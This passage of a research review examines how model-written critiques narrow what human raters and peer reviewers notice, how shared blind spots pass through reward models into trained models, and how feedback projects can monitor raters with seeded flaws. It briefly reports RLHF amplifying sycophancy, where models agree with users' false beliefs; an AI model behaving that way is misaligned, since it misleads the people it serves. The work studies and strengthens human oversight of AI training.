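The growing number of flagged reviews accounts for little of the rise. If the overlap in each row had stayed at its 2026 level and only the shares had changed, the average would have risen from 12.0% to 12.6%. Nearly all of the increase came from greater overlap within the rows, especially between two flagged reviews. Reviewers may have begun taking more of their criticisms from models, having previously asked mostly for help with wording. They may also have switched to models that agree with each other more. We can't tell from these figures how much each explanation contributed.

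Papers that attract several AI-written reviews may differ from other papers, for example by having more obvious flaws. Gusev therefore compared pairs of reviews of the same paper. Two reviews flagged as AI-written overlapped 3.0 percentage points more than two unflagged ones in 2024 and 2025, and 4.5 points more in 2026 and 2027. Across five journal sources, including PLOS and BMC Medicine, the difference was 5.4 points.

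AI-written reviews might seem more alike only because their similar wording makes criticisms easier to match. To test this, Gusev had a model polish human reviews from before ChatGPT, or rewrite them from an outline of their points. Overlap rose by less than one percentage point. He also checked whether the detector tends to flag people who make common criticisms with or without AI. Among ICLR reviews from 2020 to 2023, those with the highest detector scores did not overlap noticeably more than the others.

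But reviewers chose whether to use AI. Those in a hurry may be more likely both to ask a model for help and to raise only the most obvious problems, which would make their reviews overlap even if the model didn't influence the content.

Overlap also rose between reviews the detector didn't flag, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Gusev speculates that some reviewers take criticisms from a model and put them in their own words, which a text detector can't recognise. Another possible cause is that the ICLR review form began asking for "critical" strengths and weaknesses in 2027. That wording might direct reviewers towards the same major problems, although they listed about as many criticisms as before.

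Some of the lost variety may not matter. Between 2020–2022 and 2027, complaints about clarity fell from 24% to 10% of criticisms and complaints about typos fell from 6% to 1%, while requests for more statistical rigour rose from 2% to 7%. Authors who polish their papers with AI leave fewer typos to find, and most would probably benefit more from a comment about their statistics than from one about typos. Gusev didn't assess whether the criticisms were correct, so we can't tell from his counts whether panels now find fewer real flaws.

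Comparing the text of whole reviews is a poor substitute for matching their criticisms. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) measured the similarity between reviews of different papers, using 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews. Fully AI-generated reviews had an average similarity of 0.486, slightly above the 0.467 for other reviews. Since the papers were different, this mostly shows that AI-generated reviews share a style or make the same general kinds of comment. Gusev found that the similarity of whole reviews of the same paper barely changed between 2026 and 2027, even though the overlap in their criticisms nearly doubled.

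Reviews written with AI help also seem to leave out some of the same things that models' own reviews do. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) found that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 mentioned originality noticeably less than other reviews did. This fits with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that people wrote most of the comments about novelty. However, the difference might also arise because reviewers who care most about originality are less inclined to use AI.

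Gusev also cites a more specific sign of the models' influence, found by Ghosh and colleagues. AI reviewers take more than half of the weaknesses they list from a paper's appendix. In a sample of submitted ICLR reviews, the share of weaknesses that came from the appendix rose from 11% in 2026 to 28% in 2027.

Conferences don't always expect reviewers to read appendices, and ICML's policy said they didn't have to. A reviewer who asks a model to check the appendix may therefore report a flaw they would otherwise have missed. But if three reviewers of the same paper get their appendix comments from similar models, the second and third sets of comments may add little.

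## What does narrowed attention do to feedback data and the models trained on it?

When a critic leads many raters to overlook the same flaw, collecting more ratings doesn't correct the mistake, and a model trained on those ratings can learn that the flaw is acceptable. It is unknown whether this makes trained models worse overall, because no known study has compared flaws in the outputs of two models, one trained on ratings from people with critiques and the other on ratings from people without them. The closest experiments suggest that good information improves the data, and unaided raters have serious biases of their own.

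### Why shared errors don't average out

Suppose five raters score a summary out of seven. Each score differs from the summary's true quality by some error, and $s^2$ is the variance of those errors. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two raters' errors, the error in the average of $n$ scores has variance

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

The second term shrinks as $n$ grows, because individual slips cancel out. The first term stays the same however many raters take part, because they all make that part of the mistake. Dividing $s^2$ by this variance gives the number of independent raters who would be equally informative:

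$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

When the correlation between raters is 0.1, five raters are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones. At 0.6, they are equivalent to 1.5, and even a thousand raters would be equivalent to fewer than 1.7.

Model help can still be worthwhile if it makes each rater accurate enough. Suppose a critique raises the correlation between raters' errors from 0.1 to 0.6. Any reduction in error is a gain for a single rater, but the average of five raters improves only if the critique cuts each rater's typical error by more than 36%.

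The problem remains even when each comparison gets only one rating, because the reward model pools thousands of comparisons. Lapses largely cancel out when different raters overlook different things, but if all the raters use a critic that never catches misattributed quotations, the resulting errors all favour answers that contain them.

Some evidence suggests that sharing information makes people's errors more alike. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed 6,608 people in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. Forecasters with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training. But members of the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as members of different teams. Team membership may not have been random, so the teams could have differed in other ways. A critique is more like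 a teammate's forecast than like training, because it makes claims about the particular output the rater is judging. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI help with forecasting as a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult a single source.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, found the opposite. Participants without AI were right 67.8% of the time individually and 70.5% by majority vote. Those who had AI help during the task were right 75.5% of the time individually and 82.6% by majority vote. Voting added more with AI help because the remaining errors overlapped less, so AI can apparently correct mistakes that people would otherwise share. However, a diagnosis is a single judgement, whereas a rater looking for flaws can confirm a correct list of them and still miss one that isn't on it.

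### Why agreement can rise as the data get worse

If each rater is wrong with probability $e$ on a two-way choice, the chance that two of them agree is

$$1 - 2e(1-e)(1-\rho)$$

Suppose people working alone are wrong 30% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.1. Two of them would agree on 62% of comparisons. Suppose that with a critique they are wrong 35% of the time, but the correlation rises to 0.6. They would then agree on 82%, so a project that judged quality by agreement would choose the less accurate ratings. A model can also look more accurate when researchers score it against labels that people made with its help, as happened in the experiment on vaccine conversations.

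Some projects keep only the comparisons on which raters agree. This removes individual slips but keeps the errors that everyone makes. The best measurements of these shared errors come from panels of models, which many developers now use as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges of the same accuracy.

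Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on such tasks, so human panels seem to have more variety to lose. But the estimate comes from labels drawn at random from the pooled answers of 100 people, and the majority answer among those same people was counted as correct, so the estimate can't reflect mistakes that most people make.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested how shared errors affect training. They put wrong labels into a preference data set, kept the comparisons on which model judges agreed, and trained small language models directly on the remaining preferences. When at least 20% of the labels were wrong, the trained models favoured good answers over bad ones by a smaller margin. They detected no change in how often the models favoured the right answer, so the harm at this scale was modest.

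Low correlation doesn't guarantee good data either. In another test, Hossain and colleagues simulated a weakness that only some of the judges shared. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but the majority's decisions became less reliable.

### From a flipped preference to a trained model

Suppose a rater compares two summaries of the article about the swimming pool. Summary A gives the wrong day for the council's vote, which hardly matters. Summary B gets the day right but credits the mayor with her opponent's remark. The critic lists the wrong day but misses the misattributed remark.

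In a hypothetical group of 100 people making this comparison without help, nobody checks the day. Forty notice the misattribution and choose A, while the other 60 see no important difference and split evenly. With the critique, only 20 notice the misattribution. Of the other 80, three-quarters choose B because the only flaw they know about is in A.

| Out of 100 raters | Without the critique | With the critique |
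|---|---|---|
| Notice the misattribution and choose A | 40 | 20 |
| Miss it and choose A anyway | 30 | 20 |
| Miss it and choose B | 30 | 60 |
| **Total for A** | **70** | **40** |

The preference flips because the critique makes people less likely to notice the serious flaw, not only because it lists the minor one. If 40 people had still noticed the misattribution and three-quarters of the rest had chosen B, A would have won by 55 to 45.

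Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if 70% of raters prefer A to B, the reward model scores A 0.85 points higher than B. If 40% prefer A, it scores B 0.41 points higher.

A real reward model learns from many pairs, so it picks up general patterns. If the critic usually catches wrong dates and seldom catches misattributions, the reward model learns to penalise wrong dates heavily and misattributions lightly. When neither summary has a listed flaw, assisted raters in this example would still choose the accurate summary 60% of the time, so misattributing a remark would lower a summary's score by 0.41 points instead of 0.85.

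Developers then train the language model to get high scores without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the standard version of this method, the ideal result changes the odds of writing B instead of A as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{(r(B) - r(A))/\beta}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets how strongly training discourages the model from changing. If the model at first writes summaries like A and B equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.2, training on the assisted ratings, which favor B 60–40, leads it to write summaries like B 88% of the time. Training on the unassisted ratings would lead it to write them about 1% of the time.

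*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes the same argument about models that agree with users' false beliefs. Optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but doesn't create one, so the bias must come from the preferences the reward model learned. Even small biases can matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a preference shifting from 50% to 53%. With the same $\beta$ as above, the trained model would give the favoured kind of answer 65% of the time.

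Random mistakes usually do less damage than consistent ones. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on data with 25% random labels scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test, which was competitive with training on the original labels. With 50% random labels, it scored 75.7%. But performance also held up under one kind of systematic shift in the ratings, so consistent errors aren't always harmful. Overlooking one kind of flaw is more dangerous than many other consistent errors because it gives answers with that flaw an advantage over better ones.

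When McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, they warned that "new consistent biases in labels may degrade RLHF performance". They thought the ideal test would be to train models on feedback collected with and without critiques, but this was too expensive, so they assumed that helping contractors catch more bugs would lead to better models.

### When the critic and the trained model share blind spots

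A critic is least useful when the trained model makes mistakes that neither model can detect. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model both to write summaries and to criticise them, reasoning that the critic should then be able to detect any mistake that the summariser could. By the same reasoning, the critic will probably miss any mistake that the summariser can't detect.

A critic can also detect that something is wrong without stating what it is. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by having a model write two summaries and using two methods to pick the better one. The first used the model's estimate of whether each summary had a flaw. The second had the model critique each summary and asked people how serious the criticism was, with unhelpful critiques counted as the least serious. If the critiques conveyed everything the model had detected, the second method should have picked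 summaries at least as good as those picked by the first.

For summaries, the model's own estimate worked better than choosing by critique, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. The critiques therefore left out something useful. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model could recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries tended to be worse, so some of the gap may not have come from specific flaws that the model knew about but failed to put into words. For addition problems and reading-comprehension questions, choosing by critique worked better.

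The size of this gap in today's models is unclear, but recent evidence suggests that they share mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of paired answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Kohli found that in each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Using another company's model as the critic may therefore remove fewer blind spots than expected. Both studies tested verdicts, though, and models that reach the same wrong verdict might still list different flaws.

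Training on critic-assisted ratings can increase the share of remaining flaws that the critic misses. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 30 have a wrong figure, which the critic catches, and 10 others misread a source, which it misses. Training reduces the wrong figures to 3 but leaves the misreadings at 10. Total flaws fall from 40 to 13, but the share that the critic misses rises from 25% to 77%. In the next round, raters who check only the flaws the critic lists will find 3 of the 13.

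Developers may not discover this if they evaluate the trained model with a similar model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a chat assistant trained on preference labels that a Claude 4 Sonnet model generated without human supervision. It scored as well as an assistant trained on high-quality human labels. But the scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, so a flaw that both Claude models overlook would not have lowered the assistant's score.

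### Biases in unaided ratings

People working alone also consistently overlook some kinds of flaw. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of model outputs and another mark specific errors in them. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less.

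Hosking and colleagues then told models to write either confidently or cautiously, and compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful annotations. Crowdworkers underestimated the rates of factual errors and misrepresentations by 5 to 8 percentage points in cautious answers and by 17 to 22 points in confident ones. They also gave confident answers higher overall ratings.

This bias may already have reached trained models. Llama 2, which Meta trained with a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model in answers that people considered equally good. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the two models differed in many other ways. But it fits the pattern in the swimming-pool example, where an error the rater misses can carry over into the model, except that here a confident tone, rather than a critic's list, hides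 the error. A critic that checks facts regardless of tone could reduce this bias.

Unaided labels also contain many ordinary mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences, are noisy. Critiques could therefore improve on current practice even if the resulting data is imperfect.

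Critiques could greatly improve feedback on the flaws they list. In the summary experiment, they raised detection of deliberate flaws from 27% to 45%. If labellers always chose the sound summary when they noticed such a flaw and guessed when they didn't, they would choose correctly 64% of the time without critiques and 73% with them. The flaw's penalty in the reward model would then rise from 0.55 points to 0.97. That gain could justify some loss on unlisted flaws, unless those flaws are much more serious.

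### Experiments that trained models on different kinds of feedback

Skywork's project comes closest to comparing reward models trained on assisted and unassisted ratings. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three similar sets of answer pairs under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each set. The scores below are averages across benchmarks.

| What annotators had | Reward model's score |
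|---|---|
| Starting model, before the new labels | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a model's description of the task and guideline for judging it | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and other tools | 74.2 |

The model-written guidance added 0.7 points, which is weak evidence of a benefit because reward models trained on the three sets before relabelling already differed by up to 0.6 points. The further 2.1 points from tools are harder to attribute to chance, but annotators could use those tools to look up facts and run code as well as ask for an AI's opinion.

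These results are evidence against the idea that AI help generally ruins feedback. They don't show whether annotators overlooked flaws that the guidance left out, since a benchmark can measure only the flaws its designers knew about. The experiment also covered just one round of data collection. In a separate comparison, data filtered by models alone raised the score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3, so the annotators contributed something the models didn't.

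*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained language models with several judges and found that the most accurate judge on a fixed test was not necessarily the best one to train with. One model's quality rating reached 803, then fell to 501 as training continued. At the same point in training, a model trained with an off-the-shelf judge had a rating of 542.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, traced how a rating page affects the behaviour learned from the ratings. Participants watched pairs of a delivery vehicle's routes in a simple game and chose the better route in each pair. The researchers randomly assigned them to see how many points each route had earned, how far each fell short of the best possible decisions, or neither. Participants who saw the numbers shifted their choices towards them, even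 without being told to use them.

The researchers then worked out a reward function from each group's choices and calculated how a vehicle trained on it would behave. Choices from the groups who had seen numbers led to near-perfect behaviour more often for almost every amount of data. What raters see can therefore change what a machine learns, and here the change was an improvement. But the numbers came from the game's true scoring rules, so they included everything that mattered, which a critic's comments may not.

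In a second experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to judge routes by the points each route earned. Their choices followed that rule more closely, but vehicles trained on those choices did comparatively poorly. Getting raters to apply a rule consistently doesn't ensure that a machine will learn the right behaviour from their ratings.

### What people can add to a strong critic

A rater can add only the flaws that a critic leaves off its list, and a stronger critic leaves off fewer. Suppose a set of outputs contains 100 flaws, and having a list lowers a rater's chance of noticing an unlisted flaw from 30% to 10%. If the critic finds 40 flaws, she finds on average 6 of the other 60 instead of 18, a loss of 12. If it finds 95, she finds on average 0.5 of the other 5 instead of 1.5, a loss of one. In both cases, she adds two-thirds fewer flaws than she would have without the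 list.

If a rater mostly confirms what a strong critic has found, the developer is paying her to repeat the critic's opinion. Training is also least likely to correct the flaws that both miss, because neither the critic nor the rater penalises them.

People can do more than find flaws. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT removed false complaints, and a rater can judge whether a real flaw matters to the person who asked the question. These contributions could justify keeping people involved even if they never found another flaw. But neither requires a rater to search the whole output, so a developer has to decide whether it wants people to look for new flaws or to judge the ones already raised.

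Which cases people judge may matter more than how many. *RLTHF* (2025) compared models trained on AI labels, on human labels, and on AI labels with some human corrections. On the HH-RLHF data, the model trained on AI labels alone was preferred to the starting model 49% of the time. Adding a small number of human labels on randomly chosen comparisons raised this to 53%, and using only human labels raised it to 56%. The model did better still when the comparisons sent to people were carefully chosen, with only 6% to 7% as many human labels as the model trained only on human labels.

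Less capable judges can also help a panel if they make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open models correlated at only 0.07 on general questions. On those questions, a panel of six leading models and five small ones was less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%). The mixed panel did better on safety questions (71.3% against 68.0%), where the leading models made many more mistakes. With only 300 comparisons, though, that difference could be due to chance. Unaided people may likewise add little when a critic is nearly always right, but more when it often fails.

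## Which ways of giving help keep raters searching for themselves?

The two best-supported approaches are showing raters evidence without the model's verdict and having them answer before they see the model's view. Both have reduced over-reliance in experiments, though neither has consistently made final answers more accurate. The experiments scored single answers, not lists of flaws, so a feedback project whose raters need to find a wide range of flaws will have to test whether either approach helps with that.

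### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested the fact-checking assistant that Bridgers described in her talk. They used 1,918 sentences from real Gemini answers, which trained raters had labelled accurate or inaccurate. The assistant splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed.

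The assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people recruited online. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Sending just those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

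They then ran new sessions with ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the assistant, and the others saw different parts of its output. The table shows accuracy on the 280 hard sentences.

| What people saw | All hard sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% or 69.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
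| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

In Jain and colleagues' study, evidence alone helped people when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts helped more when it was right but made people do significantly worse when it was wrong, so the overall gain was too small to be significant. The paper gives the unassisted figure as 69.3% in a chart and 67.3% in its statistics, and the lower number fits its other results better. The 45% is estimated from the other two figures in its row.

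This is probably because someone who sees a quotation without a verdict still has to compare it with the sentence. For the swimming-pool summary, the tool could show the newspaper's report of the remark next to the summary's version and leave the rater to notice that the names differ. This works only if the tool selects the right passage.

In a later round, after many participants had practised, evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences. People working alone reached 74.1%, and the fullest help, which included a confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Practice may also explain much of the gain in the study's best result, in which a combination of the assistant and people with evidence was right 91.3% of the time. People from earlier rounds could take part in that test, and in the later round the combination scored about the same whether people had no help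 (90.3%) or evidence (90.5%).

Every form of help made people slower. A bonus for accuracy slowed them further without reducing over-reliance.

The study measured verdicts, not the range of flaws people found. If a sentence has two errors, someone who notices only one can still correctly call the sentence inaccurate. These results don't show whether evidence would help a rater find both.

### Judging before seeing the critique

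In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else, much as a model's critique might list a minor flaw and leave out the serious one.

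On those meals, people working alone identified the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% when the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. Buçinca and colleagues also tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people before they can simply accept a suggestion. People either answered first and could then revise, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it. Across the three designs, people identified the right ingredient 27% of the time, which closed a little under half of the gap, and the designs did not differ significantly from one another. Over all meals, accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%).

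People who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion presumably did about as well at first as people without AI. If so, many of them must have abandoned a correct answer after seeing the suggestion, which is a good reason to keep a rater's first list as well as her final one.

Experts who answer before seeing an AI's assessment may then make little use of it. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw an AI's assessment from the start, while others recorded their own answers first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers. They also found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

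Answering first took no longer, but people who did so missed out on some good advice. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, and those who saw its advice from the start did slightly better. Similarly, a rater who has just finished her own list might dismiss a critic's correct warning. Requiring her to accept or reject each of the critic's points would at least make her consider them, though this would take some extra time.

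Other results are discouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the people who grew more confident in a model's wrong answers had recorded their own estimates before they saw its choice. Some took their failure to find contrary evidence as a sign that the model was right.

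The eye-tracking study of mammogram readers suggests that people may also search less carefully if they know help is coming. A project could counter this by sometimes showing no critique, so that raters can't rely on getting one.

Raters may find these arrangements irritating. Participants in the meal experiment rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), though they didn't like them significantly less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can overload people and worsen their performance. Even help that arrives after the work is done got a lukewarm response in *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?*, where 51 reviewers rated their willingness to use such feedback again at 4.5 out of 7.

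### Help on request

A rater can search for as long as she likes before seeing a critique if it appears only when she asks for it. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with immediate help at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Ten developers each reviewed two real code changes. An AI assistant began one review with a summary and a list of possible problems, and in the other it answered only when the developer asked a question.

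Most developers preferred to have the AI's review at the start, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some said they would rather request help themselves when they knew the code well or wanted full control. One worried that by starting from the AI's suggestions, "maybe I could miss something else". That developer proposed looking for problems first and then asking the assistant whether there were any more, which is close to Tufano and colleagues' advice to show automatic reviews last.

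Aðalsteinsson and colleagues did not measure how many bugs anyone found, so their experiment is evidence about preferences, not about whether help on request protects against suppression. The meal experiment is slightly better evidence, because in one of its three forcing designs participants clicked a button to see the suggestion.

The main drawback of giving help only on request is that people don't ask about problems they don't suspect. A developer who never thinks about file permissions won't ask whether they are safe. A general question such as "what else is wrong?" avoids this, but raters have to remember to ask it. Slow answers also discourage people from asking. One WirelessCar developer wasn't sure how to phrase questions to get useful replies.

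### Different lists for different raters

The methods above try to keep each rater searching. Another option is to accept that lists direct raters' attention and give each member of a panel a different list. The best evidence for this comes from Porter and Votta's software inspections, where teams whose members followed different procedures found more faults than teams with a shared checklist. No known experiment has tested this approach with model-written critiques.

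In Wang and colleagues' study, the four people who read the same AI critique of a paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is a small hint that a shared critique can bring raters' scores closer together, but with four people and one paper, the difference could easily be chance.

The earlier 20-flaw example shows how much the choice of lists could matter. As before, raters find 30% of flaws without a list. With a list, they find 90% of the listed flaws and 10% of the others. Suppose three critics each list eight flaws, chosen independently of one another.

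| What three raters see | Points each assisted rater must check | Flaws the panel covers |
|---|---|---|
| No lists | – | 13.1 |
| The same list for all three | 8 | 11.2 |
| One list, shown to only one rater | 8 | 14.3 |
| A different critic's list for each rater | 8 | 16.1 |
| All three critics' lists for everyone | about 16 | 16.8 |

Raters who each get a different list cover nearly as many flaws as raters who all get all three lists, and they have about half as much to check. Even with a single critic, showing its list to one rater works better than showing it to everyone, because that rater can confirm most of the critic's points while the others search on their own.

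Giving raters different lists helps less when the critics find the same flaws. If the three lists shared six flaws and each had only two unique ones, the panel would cover 13.7 flaws, barely more than it would without any lists. Real models make many of the same mistakes even when they come from different companies, so developers should measure how much their critics' lists overlap before using several.

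Showing one rater several views has its own drawbacks. Jain and colleagues had one group read two outputs from their assistant, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This "debate" avoided over-reliance, but it also didn't help people when the assistant was right, and their accuracy on the hard sentences was 64.9%. The page had twice as much text as the next longest version, and the researchers suspect that people ignored it. Both arguments came from one model, so the result doesn't show what happens when different critics list different flaws.

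Different lists will also make raters disagree more, which can look like poor work if the project measures quality by agreement. And if raters vote on which answer is better, a flaw that only one of them knows about may not change the result. It would be safer to merge the panel's lists and have someone use the full list to choose between the answers, though this adds another step to pay for.

### Asking what the list leaves out

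A page can require raters to look for flaws that the model hasn't mentioned. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, describe something similar at Anoki, a company that generates product video ads. AI judges look for problems, and reviewers then answer six questions about each ad, even if the AI found nothing wrong. The questions cover the product, scenes, pronunciation, script, sound and captions.

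Reviewers marked a script problem in 88 reviews. In 60 of those, the AI had approved the script, so reviewers would not have seen the script question if the page had left it out whenever the AI approved. They might still have noticed the problems, but they would have had no obvious place to report them.

Raters who are required to search for problems need a way to report that they looked and found nothing. Otherwise, they may invent trivial complaints to fill the box. Telling raters where to look may not help. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants given the model's research guidance did no better overall than the others, and they did worse in the first wave. For problems the model had got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

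*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of an interface that takes people through a rubric item by item. In the trial, 11 teaching assistants commented on essays by 354 economics students. For one of two assignments, each assistant used FeedbackWriter, a tool in which GPT-4o highlights relevant sentences, judges whether the essay meets each rubric item and suggests a comment. The assistants could change any of this, and the boxes for their own comments started empty. For the other assignment, they used the same rubric without AI.

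On first drafts, teaching assistants wrote an average of 10.5 comments per essay with FeedbackWriter and 6.6 without it for the first assignment, and 15.1 and 7.5 for the second. Their comments also covered more of the rubric, and their scores varied less from one assistant to another. Several said the AI caught mistakes they had overlooked. Students who received this feedback improved their essays more, although the researchers measured improvement with GPT-4o's own rubric judgements. These students scored no higher on a later test of the same material.

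The tool didn't save time, and it could hide problems. The assistants corrected 11.3% of the AI's judgements. They found it easy to notice when the AI wrongly marked something as missing, but harder when it wrongly marked an item as satisfied. "I might skip over something", one said. An expert who checked the same AI method on 60 essays found that 15.4% of its judgements were wrong. The essays were different and experts can disagree, but the gap suggests that the assistants left some mistakes uncorrected.

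The trial by Lu and colleagues is good evidence that item-by-item suggestions lead people to say more about what is on the rubric. It can't show whether they noticed less of everything else, because the researchers did not count the problems that assistants overlooked. Assistants using FeedbackWriter added an average of 1.3 comments per essay beyond those attached to rubric items, but the researchers give no comparable figure for essays marked without AI.

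A feedback project could regularly insert realistic flaws into the outputs and record how often raters find the ones the critique doesn't mention. No known study has tested whether this keeps raters alert over months of work. The flaws take work to write. Raters may also resent hidden tests, so it would be fairer to tell them in advance that some outputs have been altered.

### A monitoring plan for a feedback project

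The Anoki project also included an unassisted subsample. After five reviewers had judged 120 ads with the AI's findings on screen, two people reviewed 60 of those ads with the findings hidden. These two marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes, whereas a majority of the earlier reviewers had marked it wrong in 58%. Reviews were also faster without the findings, taking a median of 2.9 minutes compared with 4.1 with them.

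Not all of the extra marks were real problems. Reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's findings about the product, but only 46% of its flags were right on a separate set of scenes labelled by people who hadn't seen its output. Agarwaal and colleagues note that the ads in the main review probably had more defects, but they can't tell how often reviewers accepted findings because they trusted the AI too much.

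The unassisted reviews may also have missed real problems. One reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads reviewed without AI findings and 12% in the last 20, while the median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. A long run of unassisted work can therefore make people look worse at finding flaws than they are. Mixing assisted and unassisted tasks at random spreads any tiredness equally across both.

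Suppose a project has three raters list the flaws in each of 1,000 model-written reports a week. It could monitor them like this:

1. Insert one realistic flaw into each of 100 reports.
2. Run the critic on all 1,000 reports and store its lists. It will catch some of the seeded flaws and miss others.
3. For each rating of a seeded report, decide at random whether to show the critique. Hide it for a tenth of the other ratings too, so that a missing critique doesn't give away a test.
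4. After four weeks, compare how often raters with and without the critique found the seeded flaws, separately for those the critic listed and those it missed.

This gives about 600 ratings of seeded reports with the critique and 600 without. Suppose the critic lists 40% of the seeded flaws and the results are as follows.

| Seeded flaws found | Without the critique | With the critique |
|---|---|---|
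| Listed by the critic | 40% | 90% |
| Not listed | 25% | 15% |
| All, by one rater | 31% | 45% |
| All, by at least one of three raters | 66% | 63% |

The last row applies the earlier formula for panel coverage to listed and unlisted flaws separately. Each rater finds more flaws with the critique, but a panel of three seems to find slightly fewer. The ten-point drop on unlisted flaws has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. The drop in panel coverage is much less certain, at roughly 3 points, give or take 7. Both ranges would be wider in practice, because the same people rate many reports.

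The project should decide in advance what it will do with such results. A reasonable rule would be:

- If there is no clear drop on unlisted flaws, keep the current form of help and continue measuring. A drop of less than about six points could go undetected in four weeks.
- If there is a clear drop, show the critique to only one of the three raters. At the rates in the table, this would raise panel coverage to about 70%.
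- If the rater who sees the critique still finds clearly fewer unlisted flaws after another four weeks, hide it until she has submitted her own list.
- If raters clearly miss more severe flaws, hide the critique immediately, whatever happens to the total.

The project should start measuring again whenever it changes the critic or hires many new raters. It should also repeat the test as raters gain experience, because the DeepMind participants stopped benefiting from evidence once they had practised.

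A very strong critic may list nearly all the seeded flaws, leaving too few to measure what raters find on their own. The project can then remove some of the critic's comments at random from the seeded reports, but the flaws those comments described may be easier to find than the ones the critic misses.

The plan's main drawbacks are the work of writing 100 convincing flaws a week and the loss of a tenth of the ratings, because the altered reports must stay out of the training data. A smaller project could add flaws to 25 reports a week and reach the same precision in 16 weeks, but it may have replaced the critic by then.
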